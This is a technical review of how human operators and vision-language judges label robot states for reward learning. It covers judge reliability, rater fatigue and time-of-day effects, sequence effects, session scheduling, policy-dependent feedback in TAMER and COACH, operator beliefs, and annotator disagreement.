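A vision-language model can judge thousands of clips an hour without getting tired, but its answers can still vary. Wang and colleagues asked one to judge the same 200 claims twice. The claims were about the structure of objects in generated videos, and the options were "supported", "contradicted" and "unknown". The model gave the same answer both times for 181 claims, or 90.5%. As they point out, a judge can repeat the same error, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. In a separate check, their full system for judging structure, which also uses other methods, matched a manual review in 125 of 150 cases.

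*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that such models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot behaviour when someone paraphrases the instruction. The wording of the question therefore counts as a condition under the invariance assumption, and a project should keep it constant and also test a few alternatives. Chen did not test whether paraphrasing changes RoboJev's judgements.

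The judges' agreement with people depends on the footage. In *OSCAR* (2026), a model judged 100 clips of real robots, half of which people had labelled as successes. It matched 78 of the labels, recognising 66% of the successes and mistaking 10% of the failures for successes. This corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.69 and a strict criterion of 0.43. At these rates, if only one attempt in six were successful, about 57% of the model's "success" verdicts would be correct.

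RoboJev is more accurate on the kind of robot it was trained on. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful attempts and its accuracy on failed ones, was 95.2% for a type of robot arm in its training data and 78.2% for unfamiliar robots and laboratories. General-purpose models of late 2026 scored between 74% and 79% on the unfamiliar ones, although they saw only four frames. On the public videos, RoboJev matched the human label in 93% of cases, excluding 65 that Chen had set aside as unclear.

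Ma and colleagues conclude that their automatic judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and they treat this as the upper limit for any judge. One of their comparisons cannot be right as reported. On whether the view was fully blocked, the judge disagreed with people 12.2% of the time, and people disagreed with each other 34.1% of the time. But when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the judge must disagree with one of them, so people can disagree with each other at most twice as often as the judge disagrees with them, which here is 24.4% of the time. The two reported figures probably come from different sets of labels. Even a sound comparison would show only that the judge resembles a typical annotator, including in any mistakes that all annotators share.

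A judge with the same camera image as the operator has the same blind spots, so it would be no better at telling a real grasp from a hand in front of the object. Chen notes that RoboJev cannot certify an outcome if the object is out of view, which is common with cameras on a robot's wrist, or if the video ends too early. Adding judges doesn't solve this. Two other models supplied many of RoboJev's training labels, and Chen warns that filtering for agreement between models may leave in the errors they share. He has not yet trained a policy on RoboJev's scores, so nobody knows how easily an agent would find the states that the model overrates.

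One sensible use is to let the model handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to operators with a second view. This works only if the model's stated confidence is reliable. RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average for the familiar robot arm, but by 15 points for unfamiliar robots. A team working with a new robot therefore needs new human labels before it can decide which cases count as clear.

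## Planning sessions around fatigue, time of day and order

An operator may label the same clear image differently at nine in the morning and after two hours of work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such shifts distort preference labels and carry over into the reward model. Fatigue is the most obvious possible cause, but the hour, the weekday and the order in which states are shown can also have an effect.

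### What changes during a session, and how the log shows it

When attention falls towards the end of a session, operators miss details and their sensitivity drops, so they make more errors on states with known answers and change more of their labels on hidden repeats. If only their criterion for "good" shifts, and the states are shown in random order, the share of "good" labels rises or falls over the session.

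Operators also tend to speed up, logging fewer seconds per label. Practice and carelessness both have this effect, but hidden repeats can help distinguish them. An operator who gets faster and stays just as consistent has probably learned the task.

An annotator's answers may become more alike as labelling goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured this by counting how many identical labels each of three annotators gave in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the annotators also gave more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch onwards, when kappa was falling most steeply.

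Run lengths mean little without a baseline. If labels are independent and label $i$ has share $p_i$, the average run in a long sequence is

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

In random order, three equally common labels give runs of identical labels that average 1.5 labels long. FRESH's mix of about one "good" label in six gives an average of 3.6, so five "bad" labels in a row would not be unusual there. A simple check is to shuffle each session's labels and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

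Earlier items can also influence later ones. A terrible state may make the next one look better by contrast, or the operator may treat the previous label as a reference point and stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Some people expect answers to alternate, so a "good" makes them lean towards "bad". Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for such effects with a simple model:

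$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

Here $Y_t$ is the worker's answer to item $t$, $G_t$ is the expert answer and $\eta$ is random error. If the previous answer has no influence, $\beta_1$ is zero. Anchoring makes it positive, while contrast and the expectation that answers will alternate make it negative.

Mathur and colleagues found effects in both directions. When reliable workers rated translations, $\beta_1$ was 0.030, a slight pull towards the previous score. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item set to 0.015 in the last third, so practice seems to have helped. When the more accurate workers decided which of two events came first, $\beta_1$ was −0.567 on the log-odds scale. If an answer had a 50% chance after the opposite answer, it would have only a 36% chance after the same answer. A project without expert answers can use the average label from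 other operators as $G_t$, much as Mathur and colleagues did for the translations.

### Time, fatigue and first labels at Bing

The most detailed evidence comes from people judging web pages. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analyses labels that Microsoft collects to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Judges rated pages as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, which the researchers converted to evenly spaced scores from 0 to 100. The data on time and fatigue included several hundred thousand labels from about 20 combinations of region and language. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft audited their work continually. They earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

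The researchers used mixed-effects models with the judge as a random effect, so a low average at 3 a.m. isn't just due to which judges work then. Judges also saw pages in random order, so page quality is unlikely to explain the results.

| What changed | Effect on the score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 around the average |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 around the average |
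| One more hour in the session | +1.09 |
| One more label in the session | +0.013 |
| One more page from the same website | +0.5 |

Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest in the morning and early afternoon. The day of the week could change scores by up to about two points, but the pattern varied by region. Judges in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

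A session here means a series of labels with no break longer than an hour. The figures for each extra hour and each extra label come from alternative models of the same rise, so adding them together would count it twice. They match if a judge gives about 84 labels an hour.

Judges also took 0.16 seconds less with each successive label, and their consecutive scores grew closer together. Thomas and colleagues infer that tired judges assumed a page was adequate instead of checking it. That is plausible, but the rise in scores doesn't show that later scores were less accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that their interface may have made high scores easier to click. Scores rose as people worked through the day but fell as they worked through the night, so applying the same correction for each hour worked would make night-shift labels worse.

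The first label in a session influenced the next few. If it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". If it was "perfect", they were 47% more likely to be "perfect". The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the influence disappeared some time after the tenth. A session that happened to contain mostly good pages would also produce matching labels, but that would not explain why the matches became less frequent as the session went on.

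One step on the rating scale is 25 points, so a rise of two points means that about 8 labels in 100 have moved up a step. Even small effects like these matter because Microsoft uses the labels to compare versions of its search engine, which generally differ by a few points at most. If judges rated the old version before dawn and the new one after lunch, the hour alone could give the new version a lead of up to 6.5 points. Differences between judges were larger, with a gap of 13 points between the harsher and more lenient quarters of judges.

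In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality scores fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, although it normally varied by about 0.1. The team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop, and the score returned to normal when they collected new labels. Most of the change came from judges in a few countries, many of them with large populations observing a religious festival that had just begun. Hunger or tiredness might explain the drop, but the team could not confirm this.

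Effects of this size would distort judgements less than the earlier fatigue example suggests. In that example, an uneven queue turned a 30-point difference between fresh and tired operators into an 18-point gap between states. A 6.5-point difference would produce a 3.9-point gap, which could push a borderline state across a threshold but would not make a crash look like a success. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more incentive to hurry. Nobody knows how well figures for documents apply to images of a robot.

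The direction of the drift also varies. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more labels, a small but statistically significant effect. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people who train agents tend to give less feedback over time, and less of it is positive, whereas Bing's judges became more generous during the day. A project therefore has to measure its own drift instead of borrowing a correction from another project.

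### Fatigue in robot and game feedback

Very few studies have directly measured fatigue in people giving feedback on robots or games. None of the studies below tracked how people judged a fixed set of states over several hours.

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring how consistency changes during a session. Each of 42 people compared 105 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved cans, and saw ten pairs again as a check. People repeated their choice 79% of the time with an ordinary interface and 89% of the time with the researchers' interface, which highlighted collisions and other key moments and suggested breaks. These scores combine all ten checks, so they can't show whether consistency fell during the session.

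The time per pair fell, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to learning. Thomas and colleagues attribute a similar pattern to fatigue. Boredom can set in early. In preliminary interviews after only 36 pairs, or about 15 minutes, three of twelve participants said they felt bored and mentally exhausted.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), visitors to an Amsterdam science museum spent up to 15 minutes training a video-game character by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The 498 people in the analysis gave more feedback at first and then much less. They may have tired, but the character was also improving and perhaps needed less correction.

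In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. One method required 153 comparisons between videos, but the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants had completed about 41 comparisons, at roughly 44 seconds each, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire took about four minutes, and giving feedback in their own words took about six.

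Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study rated the comparisons as much more demanding than giving feedback in their own words. One person who had just done the comparisons was still severely fatigued during the next task. This is good evidence that long series of comparisons are a heavy burden for people with severe motor impairments. However, the study measured reported workload and did not test whether participants' choices became less accurate.

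### How fast operators can judge

A rested operator will also make mistakes if states go by too quickly. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) wanted to read people's reactions from their brain waves. For comparison, they tested ordinary labelling, in which online workers watched a program move through a maze and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one.

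| Time between moves | Correct moves identified | Wrong moves identified | Comfort (1–7) | Believed they had marked every move correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 74.1% | 53.4% | 5.4 | 40% |
| 1.0 s | 69.8% | 52.6% | 4.9 | 26% |
| 0.5 s | 56.4% | 21.6% | 3.9 | 14% |

Most participants said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. Their results suggest that 1.5 seconds was too short. Even at that speed, they labelled only about 70% of moves correctly overall. Always pressing the "correct" key would have scored 80%, because the program made the right move 80% of the time. These accuracy figures exclude people who responded to fewer than half of the moves, who made up 25% of participants at the slowest speed and 43% at the fastest.

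At the fastest speed, the average key press came about 0.2 seconds after a move, barely enough time to see and judge it, so some presses were probably late responses to the previous move. TAMER allows for such delays by spreading each signal over several recent moves, according to how long people usually take to respond. A still image that stays on the screen until the operator answers avoids the problem.

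### Which countermeasures are worth using

Randomizing the order of items has the strongest support, but each operator needs a separate order. In the translation data, items that followed a highly rated translation scored 0.18 standard deviations above items that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker, so that the effects of the preceding item differ between workers and average out.

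In comparisons, each clip should also appear on the left in half of its showings. In one test at Bing, 32% of novice judges preferred a search page with a glaring green background when it was on the left, compared with 21% when it was on the right.

Spreading each type of state across different hours and operators keeps the effects of those conditions from being mistaken for differences between states, even when nobody knows which condition caused a shift in the judgements.

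Thomas and colleagues suggest limiting the number of labels per session but did not test a limit. Very short sessions have a drawback too, because each session has its own first label, which may influence the labels after it. If that influence lasts for ten labels, it affects half of a 20-label session but only an eighth of an 80-label one. Breaks are sensible and easy to add, though there is little direct evidence for them here. Lyu and colleagues combined break reminders with other aids, so we can't tell how much the reminders helped.

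Hidden repeats can reveal a problem but do not prevent it, and a single changed answer is a poor reason to call a break. The interface in that study suggested a rest after every inconsistent answer. An operator whose consistency held steady at 80% would see this message in about two of every ten checks, whether tired or not.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate fatigue and stop asking people who are tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a program to decide, image by image, whether to classify an image itself or pass it to a human expert. The program took into account how many images the expert had already handled. The researchers assumed that an expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines according to

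$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-m)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of images handled, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the highest and lowest accuracy, $k$ is the steepness of the decline and $m$ is its midpoint. With one of their example settings and a session of 200 images, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first 10 images. It falls to 85% by image 75 and to 72% by image 100.

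The method was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, whatever share of the images went to the expert. But the experts were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same formula in training and testing, even when its settings differed. The formula also ignores recovery within a session. Until someone measures a fatigue curve for people judging robot images, a project would do better to plot its own operators' results by position in the session. With the wrong curve, it might hand images to a less accurate program while the operators were still working well.

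### A schedule for 2,000 states and four operators

Suppose four operators have to label 2,000 images of a robot's workspace as good or bad, at about 20 seconds each. The simplest plan is for each operator to label 500 images in one sitting of almost three hours.

A safer plan gives each operator one short session every working day for two weeks, alternating between mornings and afternoons. Because a working week has an odd number of days, each operator's two Monday sessions fall one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the same holds for every other weekday. Two operators start with a morning and two with an afternoon, so the project collects labels at both times every day.

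| Items | Per session | Per operator, ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up states, not used for training | 10 | 100 |
| States that only this operator judges | 45 | 450 |
| States that all four operators judge | 20 | 200 |
| Repeats from the same session | 5 | 50 |
| Repeats from an earlier session | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 85 | 850 |

The four operators cover $4\times450+200=2{,}000$ different states. The first session has no earlier session to repeat states from, so it contains five extra new states instead. To compensate, the last session contains five fewer new states and five extra repeats.

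A session takes about 28 minutes. It starts with the warm-up states, so that most of the first label's influence has worn off before the real labels begin. The warm-up should include clearly good, clearly bad and borderline states. The project groups the other states by task, camera and stage of the agent's training, and gives every session roughly the same mix. The software then shuffles each session separately, keeping at least 20 items between a state and its repeat. Each shared state should come up on different days for different operators, so that one bad day doesn't affect all four of its labels.

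The plan takes about 19 hours, compared with 11 for the simplest one. The extra time allows for 200 repeats within sessions and 200 between sessions, and for separate estimates of the effects of operator, hour and weekday. The sessions produce about 1,300 first-time labels in the mornings and the same number in the afternoons. If half of the labels are "good", a gap of 4 percentage points between mornings and afternoons would be about two standard errors. Smaller shifts would probably go unnoticed, but the even mix stops them from favouring one type of state. If one session's labels differ sharply from the rest, as happened during the festival at Bing, the operator can relabel its 65 or so new states in about 20 minutes.

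## Allowing for judgements that follow the agent's progress

Shuffling protects less well against the effects of the agent's progress than against fatigue, because some states appear only late in training. Progress also gives operators a good reason to change their judgements. Someone teaching a robot to clear a table may praise it for touching a plate on the first day, expect it to lift the plate on the second, and take lifting for granted a week later.

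Animal trainers deliberately change their feedback as the animal learns. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes three of their strategies. Trainers praise a good action less as it becomes routine, and they react more strongly to a big improvement than to a small one. They also reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better. All three strategies make feedback policy-dependent, because the same action in the same state gets a different response depending on what the learner usually does.

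The first strategy may explain why people who train agents give less feedback over time, although fatigue would have the same effect. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether trainers give more feedback when the agent performs worse each time their feedback declines. If they do, fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

### TAMER and the virtual dog

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, fitted a function $H(s,a)$ to a trainer's signals by ordinary supervised learning. Their agent chose its next action by comparing only the predicted signals, without adding up future rewards, because they assumed that the trainer had already considered each action's consequences. In Tetris, the agent cleared about 66 lines in its third game, while the best of the self-taught programs in their comparison cleared 5 at that stage. Some of those programs later cleared hundreds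 of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

$H$ has no input for how well the agent is doing. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed ideal policy in the trainer's mind. Knox and Stone knew this was too simple. They wrote that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback. TAMER can therefore follow a rising standard, but it treats each change as a correction of its earlier estimate.

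MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog cut straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

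Each dog made three runs, and its behaviour was fixed in advance, regardless of feedback. In the first two runs it behaved as the participant had been led to expect. In the third, every dog took the detour. Participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the third run.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
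|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The 28-point gap between the first two groups is large, at about 1.2 standard deviations, and both differences from the "bad" group were significant. The evidence that the "bad" group's feedback was positive is weaker, because it rests on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

The experiment leaves some doubt about why the feedback changed. Participants had both heard and seen how good the dog was, so either could have shaped their responses. A contrast effect is also possible, because a detour looks better after two runs through the green squares. Showing the third run with a different dog would have tested this. If participants had been just as generous to the new dog, they would have been reacting to the order of the runs rather than to one dog's progress.

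### COACH and the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that policy might choose. The advantage is positive if an action is better than what the agent usually does there, and negative if worse.

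Suppose a robot holding a mug can leave it in the sink, on the counter or in the cupboard, outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10. Early in training it chooses them 80%, 18% and 2% of the time, so $V = 0.18\times5+0.02\times10 = 1.1$. Late in training it chooses the counter 5% of the time and the cupboard 95%, so $V = 9.75$.

| Stage | Advantage of the sink | Advantage of the counter | Advantage of the cupboard |
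|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1.1 | +3.9 | +8.9 |
| Late | −9.75 | −4.75 | +0.25 |

The trainer first rewards the agent for putting the mug on the counter and later punishes it for doing so, although a mug on the counter is worth the same throughout. The trainer also almost stops praising the agent for putting the mug in the cupboard as this becomes routine.

A reward function that pools this feedback can learn the wrong order. With 100 choices from each stage, 18 of the counter's 23 scores are early praise, and its average is +2.0. Of the cupboard's 97 scores, 95 date from when it was routine, and its average is +0.4. The counter ranks above the cupboard, even though the trainer scored the cupboard higher at both stages.

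COACH, the method MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, has no learned reward function. Each piece of feedback $f$ changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Without feedback, the policy stays the same. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for the agent receiving more feedback on more probable actions, which it takes more often.

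The method reaches a local optimum if the average feedback equals $Q(s,a)-v(s)$, where $v$ can be any function of the state alone. An operator who is equally harsh about every action in a state therefore does no harm on average, because the action probabilities always sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out. Comparisons protect against overall harshness in a similar way.

People's feedback in the dog experiment doesn't fit the advantage perfectly. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of the detour is zero, and for a good dog it is negative. The "alright" group should therefore have given neutral scores, but it gave the lowest, though its difference from the "good" group was not significant. Perhaps these participants were annoyed that the dog had ignored them twice, or were comparing its route with the shortest one all along.

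### How a reward made the robot stop obeying

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. In one, the robot had to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, and TAMER forgot part of the ball lesson while learning the cylinder one. The other required the trainer to reward a long series of past actions at once, which TAMER does not allow.

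They then built a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a correct behaviour. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with many rapid rewards, which TAMER added together into one large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. When the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

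For example, suppose the predicted signals were 8 for staying and 6 for driving, and the single reward counted as 1. TAMER treats the reward as evidence that staying is worth 1, so it lowers its estimate for staying. If the estimate moves three-tenths of the way to 1, it falls to 5.9, which is below the estimate for driving. COACH, by contrast, makes staying more likely after any reward for staying.

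These trials show that the failure can happen. They are weak evidence of how often it would, because one of the paper's authors did all the training, using strategies that COACH, unlike TAMER, was designed for.

### What followed

TAMER and COACH are now mainly of historical interest. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to high-dimensional states such as screen images, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH.

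Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a flaw in the original COACH. Its updates ignore the discount factor, so it can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives ordinary rewards or marks each action right or wrong. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if the factor were 1. Their corrected version multiplies the feedback at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They proved that it converges for rewards, right-or-wrong marks and advantages if the trainer uses one of these schemes consistently.

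More recent work has returned to learned reward functions. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed feedback from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three visual games for five or ten minutes and scored them continuously from −1 to 1. Clips that looked nearly identical often received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for its goal.

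They remedy this by comparing scores only within windows of ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score in a pair counts as preferred, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, the pair counts as a tie. A person who has become stricter over the past eight minutes is probably equally strict on both clips in a pair, so the shift cancels out.

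With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this method did better in all three games than one that predicted the raw scores. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the windows. With feedback from all 50 people, however, the method with windows did slightly worse than the raw-score method in one game. The results support short-range comparisons when the feedback is careful, but they don't prove that rising standards caused the inconsistency, because slips and delayed reactions would also give similar clips different scores. A drawback of the windows is that the method never directly compares a clip from the first minute with one from the ninth.

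### What the operator believes the agent can do

An operator can't see the agent's policy, so they have to guess from its behaviour what the agent can do, and they may guess wrong. Dandekar and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's preferences depend on this guess.

They start from an existing model of preferences based on regret, the amount of reward lost by not acting optimally. In the version that *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses, a person prefers the clip with the higher total advantage under the best possible policy. Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy the operator expects the agent to have after training. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the total advantages of the two clips under $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the idea can be written in the familiar form

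$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(A_1-A_2)}}$$

Their example is a road along a cliff. Suppose, for illustration, that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by a slower inland road is worth 6, and going over the edge is worth −100. An operator who imagines a perfect driver will prefer a clip in which the car turns onto the cliff road. But if the trained car goes over the edge 5% of the time, the cliff road is worth only $0.95\times10-0.05\times100 = 4.5$, so the inland road is better. The preference should switch once the risk is above about 3.6%.

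An operator who knows exactly which outcomes are good can still train the car to do something dangerous by overestimating its skill. Underestimating its skill is also a mistake, because it keeps a capable car on the slow road. The relevant skill is what the agent will have after training, whereas COACH treats feedback as relative to the agent's current behaviour. An operator who judges by the car's clumsy driving during training may rule out a road that it could handle once trained.

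Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $d$ be the error in the operator's belief, measured against the belief that would lead to the best trained policy, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Under their assumptions,

$$\text{lost return} \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of a loss of $d$ at every step, so the same error allows a larger loss in tasks that give more weight to the distant future. With $d = 0.5$, the loss is at most 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

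They also tested whether beliefs change people's preferences. They recruited 259 people, led different groups to hold different beliefs about the agent's abilities, and compared groups of 46. The groups' preferences differed (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. This is reasonable evidence that beliefs affect preferences and that a project can influence those beliefs, but it doesn't suggest that beliefs explain most of the disagreement in a typical dataset.

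### People are stricter with a competent robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found a larger effect with a real robot arm. Sixty people each watched it place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole if they thought it was about to fail. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed that it was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed plan.

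| Robot | Failures that people did not correct | Successes that people corrected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Incompetent | 11.3% | 2.0% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They attribute the result to people holding a competent robot to a higher standard and giving a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly failing.

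If leaving the robot alone counts as saying "good", these averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 3.2 for the competent robot and 3.3 for the incompetent one. The criterion moves from 0.31 (strict) to −0.42 (lenient). People in both groups could evidently tell success from failure about equally well, and differed only in how much failure they tolerated.

Tiredness is unlikely to explain the missed corrections. The incompetent robot needed correcting in 48 of the 64 attempts, so people may have got tired of pushing, but they missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

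The study's warning that a lack of correction is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is competent does not follow from these rates. Wang and colleagues base it on failures making up 7.1% of uncorrected attempts for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one, but those figures can't be reconciled with the table. The incompetent robot was heading for 48 failures, and people missed 11.3% of them, or about 5. They also left roughly 16 successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. The same calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%. A project that treats a lack of correction as approval should therefore be more cautious with its early, less competent agents.

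### Choosing what to do with the labels

When an agent improves during labelling, researchers can discard old labels, record which version of the policy each label refers to, model how judgements depend on the agent's progress, or ask operators to judge against a fixed standard.

Discarding old labels is simple, and giving them less weight is a milder form of the same approach, but both make the reward function less precise. Keeping only the latest quarter of the labels doubles the standard errors. It also removes most of the evidence about bad states, because the agent, now skilled, rarely visits them. The reward function may then no longer give these states low rewards, and the agent may return to them.

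Recording the policy version adds one field to the log and makes the other choices possible later. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) labels each preference with the policy that produced the behaviour, so it doesn't treat clumsy early clips as if an optimal agent had made them. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language models. But a version number doesn't show what the operator believed. Someone who last saw the agent two weeks ago may still be judging it by what it could do then, so the log should also show which recordings each operator has watched.

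Modelling how judgements depend on the agent's progress keeps all the labels usable and can make use of praise for improvement. This approach fails if the model is wrong, and the dog experiment shows that the advantage is only a roughly correct model of human feedback. Fitting a better model requires extra labels, because operators have to judge the same states at several stages of training. COACH avoids fitting a model of the operator, but it applies each piece of feedback to the agent's current policy, so old feedback can't simply be replayed to train a new agent.

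A fixed standard suits a system like FRESH, whose reward function has no input for the agent's progress. The instructions might say that a table counts as clear only when every plate is in the cupboard, with example images that do and don't meet the standard. However, a fixed standard gives the agent less encouragement. If only 2% of early states meet it, a label carries about 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when half the states meet it, and the agent gets almost no indication of which failures came close. Comparisons recover much of this information, because operators can say which of two failures is better without calling either one good. Operators should still have a written definition of "better", or they may favour whichever clip shows more progress.

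People may not follow the instruction, so the project should check whether they do. Suppose operators relabel a fixed set of 200 early states each week, and the share of "good" labels falls from 40% to 25% as the agent improves. That drop is too large to be chance, but either the agent's improvement or the passage of time could have caused it. A variant of the dog experiment can separate these two causes. Before each session, the software randomly shows the operator a few minutes of either a weak agent or a strong one. If operators label more strictly after watching the strong agent, their labels still depend on what they expect of the agent.

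## Deciding what to do when operators disagree

Even operators who label the same sharp image at the same hour, by the same written standard, will disagree about some states. One operator may miss a cup behind a bowl. Another may see the cup and still call the table clear, because they take "clear" to mean free of food. The dataset records both kinds of disagreement the same way, as one "good" label and one "bad" label for the same state.

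### Four causes and how to tell them apart

When disagreement comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, a project should correct the mistakes or the guidelines. When people are drawing on their own beliefs and experience, it should keep the disagreement and analyse it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls these cases noise and signal. For judgements of images, it helps to distinguish four causes:

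| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight or skill | Mistakes on states with known answers | Better images, training, or less weight for that operator |
| Use of the scale | Operators agree on comparisons but not on labels or ratings | Comparisons, or a separate threshold for each operator |
| Reading of the instruction | Steady disagreement about certain kinds of state, which shrinks after a rewrite | A clearer instruction and new labels |
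| Aims | Steady disagreement that survives the rewrite | Separate rewards, or an open decision about whose aims count |

Hidden repeats help with the first row, because an operator who is guessing will often change their answer. But repeats can miss poor eyesight. A colour-blind operator who can't tell a red warning light from a green one may give the same wrong answer every time, and only checking it against a known answer will reveal the mistake.

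Ghafouri and colleagues point to differential item functioning, a method from psychological testing, as a way to find differences in interpretation or aim. It compares people who are alike overall and looks for items they answer differently. Suppose two operators each call half of all states good, but one calls 80% of tables with stacked plates good and the other only 30%. If each operator has judged 40 such tables, that gap is about five standard errors. A project that searches dozens of categories will find some gaps by chance, so it should confirm any it finds on new states.

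The method can't show whether the operators understand the question differently or want different things. The simplest way to find out is to rewrite the instruction and ask again. If two operators disagreed on 40 of 200 shared states before the rewrite and disagree on 12 after it, the wording probably caused most of the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question where people interpret it differently, and personalising only where their values differ.

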